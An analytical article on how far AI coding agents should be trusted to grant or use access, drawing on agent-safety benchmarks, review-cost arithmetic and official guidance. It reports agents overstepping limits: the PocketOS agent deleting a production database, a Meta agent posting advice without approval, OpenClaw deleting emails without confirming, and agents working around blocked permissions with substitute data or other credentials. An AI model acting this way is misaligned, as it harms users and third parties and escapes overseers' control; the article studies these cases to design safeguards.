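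They ran Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with three models, in five combinations, with confirmation off. The abstract reports that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed a boundary, by affecting the wrong object or doing more than the task required. The detailed results show that this is the share of runs in which the agent acted at all. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 acted in 48.4% of runs and crossed a boundary in 55.8% of those:

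0.484 × 0.558 ≈ 0.270

So it crossed a boundary in 27.0% of all runs, the lowest rate among the five combinations. The highest was 46.3%. These rates are still high, but many of the instructions were deliberately so vague that the right response was to ask.

Agents were hardly more cautious when a mistake would do more damage. They acted in 65.5% of runs where the effects were contained and 64.0% where the action affected a shared or production system. The test included only fairly small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may be more careful. But Opus 4.6 was among the strongest models available when it deleted the PocketOS database, so a company shouldn't rely on a stronger model to be careful.

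### Why the rates can't be compared

It would be tempting to line up 10.8%, 19.51% and 55.8% and conclude that overstepping gets worse with vaguer instructions. The benchmarks differ in too many other ways:

| | Overeager benchmark | SNARE | UnderSpecBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | The same 500 for each pairing | Weighted towards those that make each agent overstep, with added pressure | 69 operations tasks, in clear and vague wordings |
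| What counts | A forbidden action from a list | A forbidden action, or an unexpected file added or deleted | Affecting the wrong object, or doing more than necessary |
| Share of what | Nearly all runs | All runs | Runs in which the agent acted |
| Main result | 0.2–27.7%, by pairing | 19.51% on average, 4.8–57.2% by pairing | 55.8–67.8%, by pairing |

The first two benchmarks give very different rates for the pairings of agent and model that they share. OpenHands with Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 1.1% of runs on the first benchmark and 42.8% on SNARE, while Claude Code with the same model fell from 27.7% to 19.6%. A company choosing between the two agents by these rates would pick OpenHands based on the first benchmark and Claude Code based on SNARE.

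Both papers support the view that a model's behavior depends heavily on the product around it, since the same model behaved very differently in different products. The first paper attributes the low OpenHands rate to the product's tendency to ask before continuing. That explanation looks weak because the researchers had switched off confirmation in OpenHands, as in the other products, and the SNARE result makes it look weaker still.

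None of these rates estimates the chance that an agent doing normal work will use a stray credential after being refused access. Estimating that would require tasks in which the agent lacks a permission, can find another credential, and can ask someone who will answer.

### Stopping to ask

A good response to a refusal gives a person enough information to make a quick decision. For the missing decryption permission, the agent should:

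1. Name the missing permission. The job's role can't decrypt with the sales key.
2. Explain why the task needs it. The company encrypts its sales files, and the script has to read them.
3. Propose the narrowest grant that would work. The role needs to decrypt with that one key, only for requests that come through the storage service.
4. Wait for an answer, without trying other credentials in the meantime.

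The first step, identifying the missing permission, can be difficult because the error message may not name it. The agent can investigate with the access it has, for example by reading the role's policy or analyzing the script. If it still can't identify the permission, it should say so. A guess presented as fact could lead the developer to grant the wrong permission, and the agent would then have to ask again.

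When the agent asks for the narrowest grant, it should also mention any alternative that needs no new access. For example, another team may already publish a daily sales total that the report could use. The developer may prefer that, especially if the files the agent was refused contain customers' names.

While it waits, the agent can finish the report's layout or write tests with invented data. If it has noticed an administrator key on the machine, it should tell the developer where the key is without printing its value, since the developer will probably want to remove it.

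In the PocketOS case, the agent could have reported in a short message that the staging credentials didn't match, named the service that rejected them, and asked for the right ones. It had no reason to propose deleting anything until someone had found out what was wrong.

No study has tested this whole procedure, but Ji and colleagues found that agents asked questions more often as the target became less clear. They attribute this to the agent having something definite to ask about when the target is missing, such as which of three branches the user means. An agent should be able to ask about a missing permission just as easily, though this is an inference from a different kind of task.

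How often agents asked the user also depended on the model and the product. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% of runs, while OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex but in 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after giving a plan or an analysis without asking anything. Ji and colleagues suspect that a dedicated tool for asking the user explains the difference, but they didn't test that separately.

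An agent that stops to ask for access at midnight may do nothing until morning, and frequent questions can bring back approval fatigue. A team can reduce both problems by working out which permissions the task will probably need before it starts and telling the agent whom to ask if one is missing.

### Stating the scope in advance

The most striking evidence for a written scope comes from 76 scenarios that Qu and colleagues ran in two versions. One version included a statement of what the user had authorized, and the other left it out. These are the overeager rates for Claude Code:

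| Model | With the statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The researchers see this partly as a problem for benchmarks, because an agent that reads the limits in the prompt no longer has to work them out. But it helps developers who want the agent to stay within limits.

The effect nearly disappeared in the larger benchmark. With GLM-4.6, the overeager rate was 14.4% when the request gave no scope, 12.2% when a project file hinted at it, and 11.8% when the request stated explicitly what was out of bounds. The difference was not statistically significant. The 76 scenarios in the smaller set were hand-picked as cases where the statement was especially likely to matter, while the larger set also varied four other features. The smaller set's results were also unstable. When the team repeated one of the conditions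 without the statement, the rate was 6.6%, compared with 21.1% earlier.

UnderSpecBench gives more convincing evidence that specifying one part of the scope, the exact target, helps. Of the runs in which an agent acted, 67.9% were fully correct when the instruction named a unique target, compared with 8.6% when the reference was vaguest, as in "the old one". Actions on the wrong object rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. Clearer wording about the intended action also helped, but less.

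The two folders, the job's role and the key are therefore worth naming in the instructions for the nightly job. A useful instruction might be: "Use only the nightly-report role. If it is refused, tell me what is missing and wait. Don't use any other credential on this machine." Nobody has tested this wording, but unlike a general request to be careful, it specifies things an agent would otherwise have to guess.

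### Limits that don't depend on the agent

Even the best of these results do not rule out serious mistakes. In UnderSpecBench, 31.4% of the runs that acted on a precisely named target still did more than the task required. The 0.0% rate in the paired test comes from 76 runs and is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.8%. In one scenario of the overeager benchmark, the request stated what was off limits and a file was marked "do not delete". OpenHands with GLM-4.6 deleted the file anyway, along with a database script that the company had to keep for compliance.

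An instruction is only one of the things in a conversation that affect what the model does, and the pressure to finish the task is another. The service that receives the agent's request never sees the instruction. Railway's API checked that the token was valid and allowed the deletion, and it would have done the same however long Crane's rules had been. Crane himself calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing". He wants services to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete on its own, such as an approval by text message or email.

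Ji and colleagues propose a check in the operating system that intercepts destructive commands and asks for outside confirmation. This could catch an agent that deletes local files, but it might not recognise the PocketOS deletion, because on the developer's machine the deletion was only an encrypted web request to Railway. The hosting company or a proxy that handles the agent's requests is better placed to tell a deletion from a change of domain.

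The simplest way to protect the retailer is to leave no other credentials for the agent to find after it is refused access. The developer can run the agent in a sandbox that contains the nightly-report role and nothing from other projects, with no command history or saved administrator login. The developer would first have to set up the role personally or give the agent temporary access to do it.

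## Deciding whether the agent should advise or apply

The developer can create the nightly-report role by applying a policy the agent drafted, or let the agent create it. A team faces the same choice whenever a task needs access that doesn't exist yet. The better option depends mostly on how much harm a bad grant would do and how likely a person is to catch it.

### Reasons to keep the agent to advice

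When the agent only proposes access, a person who knows the company decides whether to apply it and can explain the decision later. For example, a sales folder might also hold refund records with customers' bank details. The developer may remember this, but the agent can't tell from the folder's name.

Mistakes also spread more slowly when the agent only advises. A person who applies a bad policy by hand usually applies it once and may notice an odd result before going further, while an agent can repeat the error across a whole account in seconds. Anthropic describes a long session in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the small units in which a computing cluster runs programs. Claude had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. The approval classifier stopped the commands, but a person typing them one at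 a time would have had many chances to reconsider.

### Reasons to let the agent apply access

Letting the agent apply changes saves time. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight in auto mode, and its engineers review the finished work in the morning.

Autonomy also avoids careless approvals. The testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so an approval prompt may add delay but very little safety. It can also do some harm if colleagues later assume that somebody checked the grant.

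Anthropic reports that among adopters on its Team and Enterprise plans, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests. This doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference. Anthropic doesn't describe its method, so it is unclear whether it compared these users with other customers or with their own earlier work. Developers who choose auto mode probably already give agents long tasks, and they might ship more pull requests in any mode. Developers with a backlog of easy changes also have the most reason to avoid prompts. A corrected typo and a week's work can each count as one pull request, and the figure doesn't show how many of the pull requests a colleague later rejected.

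Anthropic could have gotten a much better answer from a randomized trial that made auto mode the default for half of teams in August and compared the two halves. But even if auto mode caused the whole 25% gain, little of it would come from access grants. The nightly job needs one grant and perhaps two hundred ordinary commands, so reviewing the grant would lose very little of the gain.

### Advice that led to a breach at Meta

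In March 2026, an employee at Meta followed an agent's advice and exposed company and user data to colleagues. The original report, The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, draws on internal messages and an incident report. Together with Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026), it gives this sequence:

1. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum.
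2. A software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse the question. The agent resembled OpenClaw, a personal agent that can act on its user's accounts.
3. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.
4. The employee who had asked the question acted on the answer.
5. For almost two hours, engineers could reach internal data about employees and users that they had no authorization to see.

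Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest severity level. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, a spokesperson said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. An employee told The Information that other security issues had made the incident more severe, so the bad advice was probably not the only cause.

NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* quotes Meta's defence that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The spokesperson added that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, and would have avoided the problem by knowing better or making other checks. That is probably true, but this reliance on the employee's judgement is the weakness of advisory use. People often ask an agent because they don't know the answer, so they are poorly placed to judge its reply. The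 label on the post didn't help the employee judge whether the answer was right.

Advice can also bypass checks that would apply to the agent. If a coding agent tries to open a folder to the whole company, a permission prompt or a classifier may stop it. If the agent instead suggests the command and the developer pastes it into a terminal, neither check applies, and the command runs with all of the developer's access. For the nightly job, the agent's advice is therefore safer in a policy file than in a chat message, because a colleague can review the file and an automatic test can confirm that an outsider's account still can't open the sales folder.

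The agent at Meta also did more than advise when it posted the answer itself. Similarly, Summer Yue, Meta's director of safety and alignment, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting them without confirming. Privacy Guides quotes her post saying she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Both agents were able to act, and only an instruction or an expectation was meant to limit them to advice, so an agent that should only advise on the nightly job needs a login that can't create roles.

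One incident can't show whether breaches are more common when an agent advises on access changes or when it applies them itself. A team still has to weigh the time and effort of review against the harm it is likely to prevent.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a team is considering whether a person should review a certain kind of grant before it takes effect. Let

- p be the chance that the grant is harmful,
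- c be the share of harmful grants that the reviewer catches,
- L be the average loss if a harmful grant goes ahead, and
- r be the cost of one review.

The expected loss that the review prevents is p × c × L, so a review pays when

p × c × L > r

or, solving for the loss, when L > r / (p × c).

Suppose that one grant in 500 is harmful, so p is 0.2%, and that a review takes two minutes of a developer's time at $90 an hour, or $3. A reviewer who catches half of the harmful grants breaks even at a loss of

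3 / (0.002 × 0.5) = $3,000

A reviewer who catches only 13.6% breaks even at

3 / (0.002 × 0.136) ≈ $11,000

The table also includes 5%, the testers' rate after 50 or more prompts, and 80%, an assumed rate for a slower review by somebody who knows the data.

| Review | Cost | Harmful grants caught | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes, attentive | $3 | 50% | $3,000 |
| Two minutes, at the testers' average | $3 | 13.6% | about $11,000 |
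| Two minutes, late in a long session | $3 | 5% | $30,000 |
| Twenty minutes, by the person responsible for the data | $30 | 80% | $18,750 |

The longer review costs $27 more than the attentive short one and catches another 30% of the harmful grants. It is better only when the loss from a harmful grant exceeds $27 / (0.002 × 0.3), or $45,000.

Dangerous grants are worth reviewing even at a low catch rate. If the job's role could reach the payroll folder and a leak would cost the retailer $200,000, a $3 review would prevent an expected loss of about $54, even if the reviewer's catch rate only matched the testers' average. The low rate matters more for small grants, where the same review costs more than it saves.

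The result changes if a classifier has already checked the grant, because the person can then only catch what the classifier missed. In Anthropic's study, the testers refused just 6 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the classifier would have allowed. At that rate, the break-even loss is

3 / (0.002 × 6/1,053) ≈ $263,000

An attentive reviewer who catches half of what the classifier misses lowers it to about $27,000. Adding a quick prompt to a classifier is therefore hard to justify for ordinary work, but carefully reviewing a serious grant still makes sense. These figures assume that the classifier does as well on access grants as on the clearly dangerous commands in the study, which may not be true.

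The value of p should also reflect what the team knows about the request. One in 500 might be a fair guess for routine grants, but a request for an administrator role just to read bills is far more likely to be harmful. If p rises to 10%, an attentive review breaks even when a harmful grant would cause a loss of $60. So it makes sense to let routine grants through and have a person review any request for more access than the task seems to need.

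The $3 estimate for the cost of review is probably too low for an agent that works at night, because if nobody answers the prompt, the retailer could be left without a report it needs by morning.

### What the calculation leaves out

The rule uses an average loss, which is hard to estimate when a few mistakes cause nearly all the damage. Suppose that one harmful grant in a thousand costs $5 million and each of the others costs $200. The average is about $5,200, so an attentive review pays. But a company that looks back at its last hundred harmful grants has about a 90% chance of finding only $200 losses:

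0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

It would set L at $200 and stop reviewing. Averaging also counts one loss of $5 million the same as 25,000 losses of $200, although a small company could absorb the small losses over several years and might not survive the large one.

The rule doesn't settle who is responsible either. A company usually counts its own losses, but L should also include losses to other people, such as the customers who arrived for their rental cars after the PocketOS deletion and found no bookings. There may also be good reasons for a named person to approve a grant even when the calculation comes out against requiring approval, for instance because a law or contract requires it. That person needs the time and authority to refuse, because otherwise their approval gives the company someone to blame after an accident without making one less likely.

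Finally, the rule covers one grant at a time, but some grants are harmless alone and harmful together. The nightly job has permission to read sales files and write to the report folder. A month later, another agent asks for permission to copy the report folder to the company's public website, where shops can download opening hours and price lists. A reviewer could reasonably approve either permission, but together they would make the sales report public, and a prompt about only one of them wouldn't show that.

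### Autonomy within fixed limits

A team can set limits in advance and let the agent grant access within them without review. The retailer might let its agents create roles for reporting jobs, provided those roles can't delete files, change access rules or open folders not tagged "reporting".

AWS describes several ways to limit an agent's access in addition to the permission boundary. A company can restrict a role to certain regions, tagged resources, hours of the day or source networks. It can also set organization-wide rules that bar its agents from services they should never use, whatever permissions their roles have.

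Review is meant to catch more of the harmful grants, while a limit reduces the damage from those that nobody catches. A careful review of the limit may take three hours, but the team does it once for perhaps two hundred roles. If the team spent those three hours reviewing the roles individually, it would have less than a minute for each.

The limit has to be right, however, because nobody reviews what happens inside it. If a colleague tags the payroll folder by mistake, every reporting job could reach it. The agent must also lack permission to change the tags or the limit.

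### What limits cost in success and money

Limits can stop an agent from finishing legitimate work. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Permission Denied*. Their benchmark, Boundary-Bench, gives coding agents the 89 tasks from an existing test, Terminal-Bench 2.1, under three levels of restriction. The researchers ran 12 agents, each a model with its own harness, three times on every task at each level.

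Seven of the tasks became impossible at the strictest level because they require something the policy forbids. On the other 82, the average results were:

| Level | What the agent may do | Success | Ran out of time | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Act as administrator, use any website, write anywhere | 72.5% | 12.0% | 12.8% |
| Ordinary user | The same, without administrator rights | 66.9% | 14.5% | 15.5% |
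| Strict | Also limited to 205 approved web domains and a few writable folders | 65.1% | 16.4% | 15.5% |

Removing administrator rights accounts for 5.6 of the 7.4 points lost. The strict level also limited network and file access, which lowered success by only another 1.8 points. For a team that has already stopped running agents as administrators, further limits may therefore reduce success only slightly.

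The strict policy affected the agents' success rates and costs differently. Over all 89 tasks, Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21.4%. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest rise in cost, 16.0%, and its success rate fell by 18.0 points. Davidovich and colleagues warn against ranking the agents on these results because each had only three attempts per task.

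Grok's cost for the 89 tasks rose 167.3%, from $46.20 to $123.49, but the increase was only about 87 cents a task (from 52 cents to $1.39), less than the assumed $3 for one human review. The extra failed tasks probably matter more. If each one takes 15 minutes of a developer's time at $90 an hour, they add between $1.60 a task for Grok and $4.12 for Sonnet. By this rough estimate, strict limits cost about as much as one short review per task, and they work even when nobody is paying attention.

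The agents seldom gave up when the system blocked them. The share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. In a closer study of two tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, the median cost roughly tripled, and almost all the increase came from workarounds, such as rebuilding a tool from source code or finding substitute data. This persistence is useful when an agent lacks a software package, but it is worrying when the missing item is sales data, because a nightly report built on substitute figures could look entirely normal.

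A team can predict quite well which tasks agents will fail more often under a strict policy. Terminal-Bench includes a known correct solution for each task, and 50 of those solutions still worked under the strict policy. On those 50 tasks, the agents' success rate hardly changed, falling from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. So if a team has a working script for a similar job, running it inside the proposed limits is an easy way to check whether those limits will hinder the agent.

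Nobody told the agents about the limits, and they learned of each one only when something failed. An agent that received a list of approved websites at the start might waste less effort, but the experiment didn't test this. It also measured only the drawbacks of the limits, not their benefits. Even the strict policy let the agents read files everywhere, so it would not have kept them from finding a forgotten password. The authors work at Accomplish AI, which paid for the tests.

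### More resistance for each further grant

Fixed limits are awkward for an agent whose tasks vary, because a limit wide enough for all of them is too wide for each. Under the budget scheme that Parkinson and colleagues propose, each further increase in access becomes harder to get. The price per minute for a permission is

w × s × h

Here w is the power of the permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The multiplier s rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, and h rises with repeated requests.

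Their main forbidden combination has three parts: text from untrusted sources, sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change something outside. If φ is the share of these parts that the session already has, then

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

which is 1.5 with one part and 3 with two. An agent can't buy the third part at any price. This explains the prices in their example of a coding assistant. Reading a public project's code costs 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute, and reading and writing it costs (1 + 3) × 3 = 12. The system remembers each part until the session ends, even after the agent gives up the access. An agent that has read private code and strangers' comments therefore can't post publicly in that session without an exception from its owner.

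Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a small simulation. A hidden instruction makes the assistant request access to one private repository a minute. The first uses 3.5 units of the assistant's budget a minute, but by the eighth the total has reached 49.3, and too little budget is left for a ninth. The owner then gets a single request for 22 private repositories, made during a task to summarise some comments. That is much easier to recognise as strange than 22 separate prompts. When the budget runs out, the system withdraws access to all eight.

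The rising price alone would not have kept the private code safe, since an agent can read eight repositories in seconds. The absolute ban on the third part stopped the assistant from publishing them. Parkinson and colleagues accept that a budget limits exposure but not harm, and recommend that a company either ban any access whose misuse it couldn't undo or approve each use. Their numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tested the idea on real agents. It also depends on every credential passing through the system that sets the prices. An agent could use an old token from a forgotten file, like the one at PocketOS, without drawing on its budget.

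A team can use the principle without the prices. It could let its agents read freely within a project, require a classifier's approval to write and a person's approval for a new folder, and give them no way to obtain administrator access.

### Sorting common decisions

Few teams will estimate p, c and L for every grant. They can sort grants more quickly by asking whether they could undo the damage, how much the access covers and how long it lasts. The table applies this to four common decisions:

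| Decision | Could the team undo the damage? | Breadth | Duration | Who should apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read access to a test folder | Yes, if the data is invented | One folder | The task | The agent |
| A new cloud role for the nightly job | Partly. It can delete the role but can't recall copied data | Two folders and a key | Months | The agent drafts it, a colleague reviews it, and the deployment system applies exactly that version |
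| An administrator grant | Often not, since an administrator can delete backups and create other accounts | The whole account | Minutes, if at all | A person, after a second person agrees |
| A production key | Partly. It can revoke the key but not what somebody did with it | Whatever the key opens | Until someone revokes it | A person, who stores it in a vault or replaces it with short-lived tokens |

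Whether a permission change's effects can be undone should carry the most weight in deciding if the agent applies it or only advises. The breadth of access is a weaker guide, because a broad grant over public data does little harm and a narrow grant can still leak the only sensitive file. Duration is also a weaker guide, since an agent can copy or delete a folder in seconds.

The first row applies only if the folder really is for tests. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had guessed its deletion would affect only staging. A company can make such a mistake less likely by keeping test data in a separate account, so that the agent's test login doesn't work on the live system.

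The agent could safely do more when creating new roles as the team gains experience. Once colleagues have approved ten similar reporting roles without changes, the team might set a fixed limit based on the features those roles share and let the agent create later roles within it without approval. A role outside the limit, such as one that also needs the payroll folder, would still go to a person.

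Removing access is usually safer to automate than granting it. If an agent withdraws a permission that a nightly job needs, the job fails and somebody can restore the permission the next day. But deleting a rule that explicitly denies access can grant access to a folder, even though it looks like cleanup, and removing the wrong person's access could lock a team out during an emergency.

### What official guidance recommends

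Most of this agrees with current guidance, though the guidance is less definite about who should approve what. AWS recommends temporary elevation, where a request system grants extra permissions for one operation and then withdraws them automatically. Its page on least privilege for agents relies more on permission limits and expiry dates than on a human approver, so it is closest to letting the agent act on its own within fixed limits. AWS also warns against widening an agent's permissions after an access error without finding out whether the agent should have had that access. A developer who finds that an agent's decryption request was refused should therefore find out why before approving it.

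NIST has not yet settled the question. Its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asks the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI*, a commentary on a later post by two NIST authors, suggests keeping human approval for rare, high-impact steps, because a system that asks about every tool call produces only pop-ups. The results on approval fatigue support that advice.

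The cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States are more cautious. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced their joint guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, and named privilege escalation and gaps in accountability among the risks. According to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), the agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. The nightly job probably wouldn't qualify as low-risk and non-sensitive if the sales files name customers. A retailer following this advice strictly could still have an agent write the script using invented data, and leave the role and the first live run to a person.

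*What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a summary by the authorization company Permit.io, lists actions for which the guidance requires human approval, including system resets, deletion of critical records, requests to delete logs, and outgoing network connections. Approval makes sense for the first three, which are rare and hard to undo. But coding agents connect to the network constantly to download software, so people asked to approve each connection would soon click without reading. A list of approved websites, like the one in Boundary-Bench, seems a better control for network connections.

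According to the same summary, the people who design and operate a system should decide where it needs human approval, rather than leaving that to the agent. This fits the Meta case, where the agent in effect decided that its answer needed no approval. For the retailer, this means keeping the list of grants that require a person where the agent can read but not edit it.
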